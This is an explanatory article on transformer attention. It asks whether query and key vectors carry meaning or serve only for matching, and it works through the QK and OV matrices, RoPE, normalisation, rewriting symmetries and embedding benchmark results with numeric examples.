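# Do query and key vectors in transformers carry meaning, or do they only serve for matching?

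## How an attention head uses queries, keys and values

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. To move information from one place in a text to another, its attention layers compute a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. On a common view, queries and keys only determine which tokens the information comes from, and only the values carry meaning. The arithmetic of attention helps show whether this view is right.

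A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is typically one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. The model first looks up each token's vector in a learned table. In the original transformer, from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), these vectors had 512 components.

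From then on, each position in the text has a running vector, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth it equals the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position. It can therefore hold much more than the token's identity. After a layer or two, the vector at "Ralph" may also encode the word before it, because an attention layer has copied that information across.

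Attention layers carry information between positions, while feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

### The computation step by step

Take one head, and a position $i$ that gathers information from positions $j$. Write $x_i$ and $x_j$ for the residual vectors there. The head multiplies each residual vector by three learned matrices:

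$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The results are the query of the searching position, and the key and value of a position it may look at. They are much smaller than the residual vector. With eight heads and 512 components, Vaswani and colleagues gave each head vectors of $d = 64$. Every position produces all three, so the token that searches at one moment can be the token found at the next. (The formulas leave out bias terms and the normalisation that rescales a residual vector before a head reads it. Elhage and colleagues show that all of this, apart from one scaling factor per vector, folds into the matrices.)

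The head then compares the query with each key. It multiplies the two vectors component by component, sums the products, and divides by the square root of $d$. This gives the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues justify the division with a calculation. If the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of the two vectors has variance $d$. With 64 components, the scores would have a standard deviation of 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspect that scores this large push the next step, the softmax, into a region where its gradients are too small for training. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ brings the standard deviation back to 1.

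Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum runs only over positions up to $i$ because a model that generates text from left to right must not use later positions. The model sets the scores of those positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. All of a head's weights on a given text make up its attention pattern.

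Next the head adds up the values, each in proportion to its weight, and multiplies the sum by a fourth learned matrix, the output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to the size of the residual stream:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad o_i = W_O r_i$$

Finally the layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_i$$

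In a small example with two tokens, the query is (2, 1) and the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without scaling, the dot product of the query with the first key is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and with the second it is 1. The softmax of these scores gives the weights $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 0.73$ and $e^1/(e^2+e^1) \approx 0.27$.

| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
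| First | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.73 | (1, 0) | (0.73, 0) |
| Second | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 4) | (0, 1.08) |

The weighted sum is about (0.73, 1.08), which the head would then multiply by the output matrix. If we had kept the scaling, the scores would have been 1.41 and 0.71, and the weights would have been slightly more even, at 0.67 and 0.33.

The query affects this result only through the two weights. A query of (3, 2) would give scores of 3 and 2 but the same output, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A query ten times as long, (20, 10), would put 99.995 percent of the weight on the first token, so lengthening a query makes the head select more sharply. The weights are a poor guide to how much each token contributes. Here the second token gets only about a quarter of the attention but supplies the larger component of the output, because its value is longer. The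 textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values* gives the reverse case, in which a token with the value (0, 0) takes 24 percent of the weight and adds nothing to the output, though it reduces the other tokens' contributions.

### The QK matrix and the OV matrix

Nothing after the score uses the query or the key again. One can therefore put their definitions into the formula for the score and merge the two matrices:

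$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK matrix. It takes two residual vectors and returns a number, and in the plain form of attention it fixes every score the head can give. The same merger works on the other side. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the OV matrix, and it fixes what the head writes about a token it attends to:

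$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

In practice, models keep the query and key matrices separate because the combined QK matrix is larger. At the original transformer's sizes, the QK matrix has 512 × 512 = 262,144 entries, while the query and key matrices have 65,536 together. Its rank, the number of independent directions it can use, is still at most 64, because queries and keys have only 64 components each.

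Elhage and colleagues infer from the merged form that which tokens a head takes information from is separable from what it takes and how it writes it. This separation applies only to the matrices. Both matrices act on the same residual vectors, so the same property of a token can affect both its score and its contribution.

### Position and the KV cache

The formulas so far do not account for word order. Vaswani and colleagues encoded it by adding a pattern of sines and cosines, different for each position, to the token vectors before the first layer. This put position information in the residual stream, so queries, keys and values could all carry it.

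Many current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, instead. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call it a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D data. RoPE groups the components of each query and key into pairs, treats every pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. A rotation does not change a vector's length, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out, and the score comes to depend on position only through the distance between the two tokens. If $R_j$ is the rotation for position $j$, then

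$$(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j$$

Suppose one pair of dimensions turns by 30 degrees per position, and both the query and the key have the values (1, 0) there. With the query at position 5 and the key at position 2, the query's pair has turned by 150 degrees and the key's by 60, so they are at right angles and add nothing to the score. The same is true at positions 105 and 102, which are also three apart. At neighbouring positions the angle between them is only 30 degrees, and the pair adds 0.87. Different pairs turn at different speeds, so some dimensions respond to distance quite differently from others, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates.

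The formula for RoPE in *Translution* (2025) rotates queries and keys but not values. Position therefore enters at the matching step and, as Elhage and colleagues note, stays out of the residual stream. RoPE also puts a rotation between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$, so the QK matrix is different for each distance between tokens.

A model that generates text adds one token at a time. Earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so their keys and values do not change when a new token arrives. The model stores these keys and values in the KV cache and computes only the new token's query, key and value at each step. It can discard old queries, because each query is used only at its own position. The drawback is that the cache uses memory. According to *Queries, Keys, and Values*, one attention layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, stores about 1.6 million numbers for a text of 1,024 tokens,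 because each of its 12 heads stores a 64-component key and a 64-component value for every token.

### Features, probing and activation patching

To study what these vectors contain, researchers usually break them into features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for an identifiable property, such as "is a fruit". Single components rarely work for this because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, nothing in the architecture ties a property to one component of a query, key, value or residual vector. One could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same model. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write a residual vector as a sum of features, each multiplied by how active it is, plus a bias and a remainder that the features miss. They find the features with sparse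 autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a vector from a few active directions out of a large set.

Probing tests whether a property can be predicted from a vector. For example, a researcher collects the keys that a head produces for thousands of words, labels each word as a fruit or not, and trains a simple classifier, often a linear one, to predict the label from the key. If the classifier succeeds on words it has not seen, the keys contain the information in an accessible form. The model may still not use that information, since a probe can detect a property that $W_K$ just happened to preserve when it compressed the residual vector.

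Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular internal vector to make its prediction. The researcher runs the model on two texts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Poland is", and replaces a vector in the first run with the corresponding vector from the second. If the prediction moves from Paris to Warsaw, the vector causes at least part of the difference between the two answers. Because a head computes keys and values separately, the researcher can patch a token's key without changing its value, or the reverse, which makes the method well suited to finding out what each one does.

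### Where the names come from

Attention was in use before the terms "query", "key" and "value" were applied to it. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) used it so that a translation model would not have to compress a whole sentence into one vector of fixed size. The model kept a vector, called an "annotation", for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, it scored all the annotations against its current state, applied a softmax to the scores and used the results as weights in a sum of the annotations. Each annotation therefore served both for matching and as the content retrieved.

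In the same year, *Neural Turing Machines*, by Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), used the word "key" for what is now called a query. Their network's controller emitted a "key vector" to compare with each row of an external memory. The network could address memory by content or by location, a contrast that Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019) later applied to attention in *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*.

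*Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) used the words "query", "key" and "value" in roughly their present roles. Its system answered questions about films from a memory of key-value pairs. For the fact that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, the key held the film and the relation "directed by", and the value held "Ridley Scott". The designers chose what to store in each, aiming for keys that resembled questions and values that resembled answers. Using Wikipedia articles instead of a database, the system answered 76.2 percent of test questions correctly, compared with 69.9 percent for an earlier memory network that did not separate keys from values.

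A few months before the transformer, Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) brought separate keys and values into language models in *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling*. They argued that a single output vector was being used for too many things at once: predicting the next word, matching, and storing content for later use. So they divided the vector into parts, using one as the key and another as the value.

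Vaswani and colleagues kept the three roles of query, key and value, and let the model learn a separate matrix for each. In *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) trace the notation to earlier work and credit Vaswani and colleagues with popularising it. They also suggest reading a query literally as a question.

Teachers have long explained queries, keys and values by comparing them to a database. *Queries, Keys, and Values* starts with a table of two records, in which key 2 has the value 10 and key 5 has the value 20. An exact lookup of 5 returns 20, and an exact lookup of 4 returns nothing. A soft lookup of 4 weights the two keys by their closeness to 4, at about 0.05 and 0.95, and returns 19.5. The comparison fits the mechanics of attention well, but it fits the origin of the keys less well. A database designer can pick keys that reveal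 nothing about the records, such as serial numbers, whereas an attention head computes a token's key and value from the same residual vector, using matrices that were trained together.

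## The argument that queries and keys serve only for matching

The common view that queries and keys only select tokens, or search-key view, rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A query and a key affect a head's output only through their score.
2. The head adds up only values, and only their sum goes on to the residual stream.
3. The scores depend only on the QK matrix, so one could rewrite the individual queries and keys without changing anything the model does.

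The conclusion is that queries and keys are used for lookup, and values carry the content. *Thin Keys, Full Values* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes selecting tokens as "a ranking problem, not a representation problem", and says that values "carry rich representations".

This conclusion has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a head never writes its queries and keys to the residual stream. In the strong form, queries and keys represent nothing, so a key is just a serial number. The memory network that answered questions about films retrieved only its values, but each key held a film and a relation, so only the weak form is true of it.

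### From the score to the output

Premise 1 follows from the formulas for any single head. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which someone runs a model twice, recording every head's attention pattern on the first run and inserting the recorded patterns on the second instead of computing new ones. In a model made only of attention layers, the second run's predictions before the final softmax are a linear function of the tokens, and the queries and keys are no longer needed.

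The premise also explains a kind of mistake that Elhage and colleagues often found in models with a single attention layer. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The word "keep" supplies the key and the value, while "in" or "at" supplies the query. The query affects only how much "keep" contributes, not whether that contribution favors "mind" or "bay".

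However, premise 1 covers only one head in one layer. The head's output enters the residual stream, and later layers compute new queries, keys and values from that stream. The same content can therefore be part of a value in one layer and part of a key in the next.

Premise 2 is correct about what a head adds up, although the choice of weights can also carry information into the sum. The first two premises establish the weak conclusion but not the strong one, because a single number can depend on a great deal of content. Suppose a head gives a high score exactly when the searching token calls for a fruit and the other token is a fruit. The score passes on only how well the two match, but to compute it, the head needs a key that differs between fruits and other things.

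The argument has a similar gap at the softmax, which keeps only the differences between scores. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) treats this as a fact about the softmax, not about the earlier computation of queries and keys. Discarding a distinction at a later step does not show that it was absent earlier.

### Rewriting queries and keys

Premise 3 seems to go further, because it suggests that the individual vectors are arbitrary. To derive it, take any invertible matrix $A$ with as many rows and columns as a query has components. Multiply every query by $A$ and every key by the inverse transpose of $A$:

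$$q_i' = A\,q_i, \qquad k_j' = A^{-\top} k_j$$

The two matrices cancel in the dot product:

$$q_i' \cdot k_j' = q_i^\top A^\top A^{-\top} k_j = q_i^\top k_j = q_i \cdot k_j$$

One can build the change into the weights by replacing $W_Q$ with $A W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $A^{-\top} W_K$. Only the queries and keys change, while the QK matrix and the model's outputs on every text stay the same.

In the earlier example, the query is (2, 1) and the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose $A$ doubles the query's first component and halves its second. The inverse transpose of $A$ then halves each key's first component and doubles its second.

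| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 1) | (4, 0.5) |
| First key | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Second key | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Scores before scaling | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Cosine of query and first key | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Cosine of query and second key | 0.45 | 0.12 |

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. After the rewriting, the query points almost exactly along the first key, although the head behaves as before. The angle between two keys is no more stable. The matrix

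$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns the query into (2, 3) and the keys into (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The scores are still 2 and 1, but the keys, which were at right angles, now have a cosine of −0.71.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude from this that a quantity belongs to the weights and not to the function if two sets of weights compute the same function but give different values for it. By this test, the lengths and cosines of queries and keys belong to the weights. Their example is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by using the cosines between stored keys to choose which tokens to delete from the KV cache. KeyDiff could delete different tokens in two versions of a model that have identical outputs. Yao, Li and Liu do not dispute that KeyDiff works, but they doubt explanations of its success that rely on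 the geometry of the keys.

The simplest rewriting multiplies all of a head's queries by a number $c$ and divides its keys by $c$. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) used this rescaling to test a common way of ranking heads by importance, based on the size of the gradients of their weights. Kim made two versions of an ELECTRA language model that classified the sentiment of sentences and gave identical predictions. Kim used the ranking to choose 22 heads to remove from each version, and four of the 22 differed. After the removal, one version classified 94.84 percent of the validation sentences correctly and the other 50.92 percent.

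Engineers also exploit this freedom. *FPTQuant* (2025) merges such transformations into a model's query and key matrices when preparing the model for storage at lower numerical precision. *Thin Keys, Full Values* approximates the key matrix as a product of two smaller matrices and moves one of them into the query matrix, so that the KV cache can hold shorter keys.

### Values have the same freedom

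Premise 3 is therefore true of plain attention, but it is just as true of values. Multiply every value by an invertible matrix $B$, and replace the output matrix $W_O$ with $W_O B^{-1}$. The head's output does not change:

$$W_O B^{-1} \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, B\, v_j = W_O \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The values in the earlier example were (1, 0) and (0, 4), and their weighted sum was about (0.73, 1.08). The second token supplied the larger component. If $B$ multiplies the first component by 4, the values become (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the sum becomes (2.92, 1.08). Now the first token supplies the larger component. The new output matrix divides the first component by 4, so the residual stream receives the same vector as before.

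The main objection to using premise 3 in the argument is that the same reasoning applies to values. If being able to rewrite keys showed that they carry no meaning, being able to rewrite values would show that values carry none either, but the search-key view claims that they do. Real systems make use of the freedom to rewrite both. McCormick's *Reframing Attention* describes how the language model DeepSeek-V2 allows engineers to fold part of the key computation into the query matrix and part of the value computation into the output matrix.

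*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof that, in plain attention, the only other freedom is to reorder the heads. The proof assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same QK matrix, which is true of almost all possible weights. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reaches the same result and also proves that the rewritings of queries and keys are independent of those of values and outputs. In its experiments on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, permitted rewritings preserved the outputs to machine precision, while other changes produced large errors. Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. When keys and values have the same number of components, half of the redundancy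 is in the queries and keys and half is in the values and outputs.

A defender of the search-key view could reply that the output matrix always undoes the rewriting of a value, so the vector $W_{OV} x_j$ that reaches the residual stream stays the same. This is right, but the score also stays the same when the query and key are rewritten. The remaining difference is that a value yields a vector, while a query and key together yield one number. The first two premises already contain this difference, and premise 3 adds nothing to it.

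### What survives every rewriting

The scores survive, and with them the attention weights. So does the QK matrix, which makes it possible to state facts about matching without mentioning any particular query or key. Let $f$ be a feature of the searching token's residual vector, such as "calls for a fruit", and $g$ a feature of the other token's vector, such as "is a fruit". In plain attention, each unit of the two features together adds

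$$\frac{f^\top W_{QK}\, g}{\sqrt{d}}$$

to the score, whatever $A$ someone chooses. If this number is large and positive, the head favours that combination of meanings.

Rewriting queries and keys with an invertible $A$ also preserves certain subspaces of the residual stream. In the original transformer, a key matrix reduced a residual vector from 512 components to 64, so at least 448 independent directions in the residual stream had no effect on a head's keys. An invertible $A$ cannot make any of these directions affect the keys, or stop a direction that did affect them from doing so. One can therefore identify which parts of the residual stream a head uses for its queries and which for its keys. Yao, Li and Liu contrast studies that compare heads through such subspaces, which no rewriting can affect, with studies that compare directions inside the query and key spaces.

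It is also possible to compare two keys in a way that does not depend on $A$. Yao, Li and Liu propose a distance based on how much the score would change, on average over the model's queries, if one key replaced the other:

$$D(k_1, k_2)^2 = \text{average over } q \text{ of } \big(q \cdot (k_1 - k_2)\big)^2$$

For the single query in the example, the distance is the difference between the scores 2 and 1, and it is the same in all three versions. Two keys are close by this measure if the queries give them nearly the same scores, even if the angle between the keys is large.

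Most importantly for the strong conclusion, whatever a linear probe could read from the keys remains readable. Suppose a probe multiplies each key by a list of weights $w$. After the rewriting, a probe with the weights $A w$ gives the same result:

$$(A w) \cdot (A^{-\top} k) = w \cdot k$$

In the table above, a probe with weights (1, 0) gives 1 for the first original key and 0 for the second. A probe with weights (2, 0) gives the same results for the rewritten keys. Rewriting therefore undermines claims about the lengths and angles of keys, but it cannot remove information from them.

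One could object that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles in a trained model are real facts about it. Yao, Li and Liu accept this but argue that researchers must show that a geometric pattern recurs across training runs before attributing it to anything more general than that model.

### RoPE and normalisation

The derivation of premise 3 assumed plain attention. With RoPE, the dot product after a rewriting is

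$$q_i^\top A^\top R_{j-i}\, A^{-\top} k_j$$

This equals the original $q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j$ for all queries and keys only if $A^\top R_{j-i} = R_{j-i} A^\top$ at every distance. So $A$ must commute with the rotations, meaning that applying $A$ and then a rotation gives the same result as applying them in the opposite order.

Within one pair of components, a rotation by an angle $\alpha$ is a mixture of the identity and a quarter turn:

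$$R = \cos\alpha \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \sin\alpha \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every matrix commutes with the identity, so the only condition comes from the quarter turn. Multiplying a general 2 × 2 matrix by the quarter turn in both orders and comparing the entries leaves only matrices of the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & -b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}$$

Such a matrix turns the pair by some angle and stretches it equally in all directions. $A$ cannot mix different pairs, because they turn at different speeds. With 64 components there are 32 pairs, each with one angle and one stretch factor, so $A$ has 64 free numbers, compared with 64 × 64 = 4,096 in plain attention.

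The matrix that doubles the first component and halves the second is not of this form. If the two components make up one RoPE pair, it changes the model. At a distance where the rotation is a quarter turn, the first key's score goes from 1 to 0.25 after the rewriting. If the components belong to different pairs, doubling the first pair and halving the second leaves the scores the same at every distance, but the cosine with the first key still goes from 0.89 to 0.99 when the two tokens are at the same position. As Yao, Li and Liu point out, RoPE reduces the freedom without making lengths and angles meaningful.

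Tran and colleagues, and Wang and Wang, both show that RoPE does not reduce the freedom of the value and output matrices. In a model with RoPE, premise 3 is therefore more true of values than of queries and keys.

Some recent models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, also normalise queries and keys before comparing them, to stop the scores from growing too large during training. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the usual formula, which for a query is

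$$\hat q = \frac{q \odot \gamma}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{m} q_m^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component, $\gamma$ is a learned gain that is the same for all tokens, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Keys use the same formula with their own gain.

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* that normalisation removes the differences in query and key length between tokens, but keeps their directions and a shared gain. Length matters because the dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A longer query sharpens the head's selection, and a longer key strengthens its token's effect on the scores of all queries.

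Normalisation also restricts the rewriting, because $A$ must now keep the lengths of all vectors in proportion. Only rotations and reflections do this, apart from an overall scaling that the normalisation cancels. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that normalising commutes with every rotation and reflection if the gain is a single number. The inverse transpose of a rotation or reflection is the matrix itself, so queries and keys are transformed in the same way and the angles between them stay the same. Without RoPE, and ignoring $\epsilon$, the score is then a constant times the cosine, which in plain attention depends on an arbitrary choice. A gain with a separate number for each component weights some components more than others and also rules out most of the rotations.

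The table lists the remaining freedom for a head with 64 components, leaving out the overall scaling and assuming that any normalisation uses a single-number gain.

| Matrices | Permitted rewritings | Free numbers | Angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key, plain attention | Any invertible matrix | 4,096 | Can change |
| Query and key with RoPE | Turn and stretch each pair | 64 | Can change |
| Query and key, normalised | Rotations and reflections | 2,016 | Stay the same |
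| Query and key, normalised, with RoPE | Turn each pair | 32 | Stay the same |
| Value and output, in all four cases | Any invertible matrix | 4,096 | Can change |

Tao and colleagues also tested whether models use the lengths of keys. In models with 190 million parameters, they swapped key lengths between tokens at the same position in different texts and left the directions unchanged. The prediction loss rose by 0.188 in a standard model but by only 0.00012 in a normalised one. So the standard model's keys hold information about individual tokens that helps it predict text, which counts against the strong conclusion.

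The size of the effect depends on the particular weights, though. In the worked example, both original keys have length 1, so exchanging their lengths changes nothing. Exchanging the lengths of the rewritten keys, (0.5, 0) and (0, 2), would turn them into (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) and change the scores from 2 and 1 to 8 and 0.25.

### Where researchers stand

Researchers who place the content in the values usually have a practical aim. *Thin Keys, Full Values* seeks to shorten the stored keys, on the grounds that matching needs few dimensions. This argument does not require the conclusion that keys carry no meaning. The paper lists syntactic roles, semantic clusters and positional patterns among the categories that a head must tell apart when it selects tokens. A key that separates semantic clusters represents at least its token's cluster.

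Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, argue that a sentence influences the text after it mainly through its values. They split long documents in two and tried to match each first part to its second part by comparing averaged vectors. In the deeper layers, they matched more pairs correctly with averaged values than with averaged hidden states (the residual vectors). This supports the claim that values carry content, but the experiment did not include queries or keys, so it cannot show that queries and keys carry less. Values are computed from the residual vectors and cannot contain information missing from them, so the advantage must come from how values represent the information.

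*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) instead interprets keys as holding roles, values as holding whatever fills those roles, and queries as specifying which role to look for. In "The dog chased the cat", a key might mark "dog" as the subject while the value holds "dog" itself. A query for the subject would match that key, and the head would retrieve the value. This interpretation is compatible with the weak conclusion but not the strong one, because being the subject is part of what a word means in its sentence.

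Dhayalkar offers an interpretation, not an experiment, and accepts that it fits real models only approximately. It should fit best when attention is concentrated on few tokens and the keys for different roles are nearly at right angles. In plain attention, the angles between keys depend on the choice of $A$, so two keys at right angles under one choice can have a cosine of −0.71 under another. A better test would be whether each query scores the role it should retrieve above the others.

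Elhage and colleagues describe keys, queries and values alike as "intermediate results in the computation of the low-rank matrices" $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$, and note that it can be useful to describe a transformer without them. On this view, the question of what a key means by itself is poorly posed, and it is better to ask which properties of two tokens raise their attention score and what the head outputs once it attends.

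In plain attention, the line between query and key can also be moved without changing the scores. McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, applies the whole QK matrix to the searching token and calls the result a "pattern", which the head compares directly with the other tokens' residual vectors. Each residual vector then serves as the key, though it contains everything the model has computed at that position and so is clearly not empty.

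A pattern has the same size as a word's embedding, so one can look for the words whose embeddings are closest to it. McCormick did this for "happy" in one first-layer head of the language model BERT and found "make", "making", "made", "makes" and "people". These words recognisably go with "happy", as in "make people happy", but one word in one head does not show how common such readable patterns are.

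## What "carrying meaning" can mean, and what can be read from each vector

The strong form of the search-key view treats a key as a serial number that represents nothing. Whether that is right depends on what it takes for a vector to carry meaning. The phrase can refer to four different things:

1. Decoding: someone who has only the vector can work out a property of the token.
2. Closeness: tokens with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together.
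3. Use: the head's attention scores depend on the property.
4. Delivery: the property reaches the token that is looking, where later layers can work with it.

The weak form of the claim that queries and keys serve only for matching is just that they don't deliver any content, while the strong form is that they also don't carry meaning in the other three senses.

One vector can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a head might attend to a fruit in a list and copy whether the word is singular or plural, which a model may need to choose between "is" and "are". Suppose the first component of every key is 10, the second is 2 for fruits and −2 for tools, and the third is 1 for singular words and −1 for plural ones. Each value vector has a single component, which encodes whether the word is singular or plural. The query is (0.2, 1.5, 0).

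| Token | Key | Score before scaling | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (10, 2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| pears | (10, 2, −1) | 5 | −1 |
| hammer | (10, −2, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| saws | (10, −2, −1) | −1 | −1 |

In the list "saws, hammer, apple", the unscaled scores give "apple" 99.5 percent of the attention, and the head outputs almost exactly 1, for singular. The searching token receives this number information from the value. The value does not contain the fact that an apple is a fruit, although the match depended on that fact. The key also contains the word's number, but the query's third component is zero, so number does not affect the score.

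All the keys look nearly alike when compared by cosine, which is 0.98 between "apple" and "pears" and 0.92 between "apple" and "hammer". Subtracting the average key, (10, 0, 0), changes these cosines to 0.6 and −0.6, which separates the fruits from the tools. "Apple" and "hammer" are then far apart even though both are singular.

| Test | Fruit, in the key | Number, in the key | Number, in the value |
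|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closeness | Faintly, until one subtracts the average key | No | Yes |
| Use in matching | Yes | No | No |
| Delivery | No | No | Yes |

### Shelf numbers and subject headings

A library could shelve its books in order of arrival, so book 4,172 might be about beekeeping and book 4,173 about Roman law. A reader can use the shelf number to find a book, but not to learn its subject. The subject heading "Beekeeping" also helps a reader find the book, and it describes what the book is about. Both labels are search keys, so showing that a vector is used for search does not settle whether it carries meaning.

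Books with neighbouring shelf numbers can have unrelated topics, while books under "Beekeeping" and "Wasps" have something in common, so only descriptive labels pass the closeness test. Shelf numbers could still pass the decoding test, because someone with the catalogue could memorise the topic of every numbered book. Memorising would not help with a new book, which is why researchers test a probe on words that it did not see in training.

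Arbitrary and descriptive labels also require the searcher to have different information. A reader who wants a book about bees can't work out that its number is 4,172 and must look it up in the catalogue. An attention head has no catalogue. It computes its query from the searching token's residual vector, so it can match on an arbitrary label only if the model has already supplied that label at both positions, as it does with position information. To match on a descriptive label, the head needs that vector to contain only some indication of the content to match, such as "calls for a fruit".

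### Why decoding proves little

A linear probe with weights $w$ that reads "is a fruit" from the keys is also a linear probe on the residual vector $x$:

$$w \cdot k = w \cdot (W_K x) = (W_K^\top w) \cdot x$$

Its success therefore shows only that the key matrix preserved a property that the residual stream already contained.

An untrained, random matrix would also roughly preserve the distances between residual vectors. Applying a 64 × 512 matrix of suitably scaled random numbers to two residual vectors typically changes the squared distance between them by about $\sqrt{2/64}$, or 18 percent. Words that were far apart mostly stay far apart, so a fair test of a trained key matrix would compare it with a random one.

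The point is stronger for a whole layer. In the language model Llama-2 7B, the keys of all the heads in one layer have 4,096 components together, as many as the residual vector. A square matrix of that size is almost always invertible, at least in principle. One could then recover the normalised residual vector from a layer's keys, and compute its values from its keys:

$$v = W_V W_K^{-1} k$$

Here the matrices are those of all heads stacked together. RoPE does not prevent this, because anyone who knows the token's position can undo the rotation. So a layer's keys and values hold the same information, except in directions that a matrix shrinks too much to measure easily. They differ in format, so a property that produces large differences between values may produce only small ones between keys.

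### Sentence embeddings from queries, keys and values

Zhang and colleagues, whose work on splitting documents compared values with hidden states, also compared values with queries and keys. They ran each text through Llama-2 7B, averaged one kind of vector over tokens and layers, and used the result as a sentence embedding, a single vector that stands for the whole text. They did not train anything for this comparison. Fourteen tasks from MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tests, gave these scores, of which the table shows a selection:

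| Task | Values | Queries | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 tasks | 50.94 | 37.10 | 37.08 |
| SciFact: find evidence for a scientific claim | 52.41 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| NFCorpus: find medical documents | 23.52 | 1.84 | 1.85 |
| ArguAna: find a counterargument | 44.26 | 22.30 | 19.08 |
| SprintDuplicateQuestions: spot duplicate questions | 73.75 | 47.51 | 49.62 |
| STSBenchmark: rate the similarity of two sentences | 61.72 | 53.05 | 55.83 |
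| EmotionClassification: name the emotion | 39.54 | 35.17 | 36.24 |
| Banking77: sort bank customers' questions | 75.19 | 69.74 | 71.05 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the division of labour that the search-key view describes. Values did best on every task, but the gap varies a great deal, and the three retrieval tasks (SciFact, NFCorpus and ArguAna) account for half of the average difference between values and keys. On Banking77, averaged keys give the right category 71 percent of the time, while random guessing among the 77 categories would be right about 1.3 percent of the time, so keys plainly contain a lot of information about what the customer wants.

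Much of the unevenness may come from how each task uses the embeddings. For Banking77 and EmotionClassification, MTEB trains a small classifier on labelled examples, and the classifier can learn which directions matter. These tasks therefore test decoding, and keys trail values by only 4.1 and 3.3 points. Retrieval compares embeddings directly, so it tests closeness. The 24.1-point gap on SprintDuplicateQuestions fits this explanation, because that task also compares embeddings directly, although Zhang and colleagues group it with the classification tasks.

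This cannot be the whole explanation, since STSBenchmark also relies on direct comparison and its gap is only 5.9 points. Retrieval is more sensitive to distorted distances, though, because the score counts only the first ten results from a large collection, and even a modest distortion can push the right document out of them.

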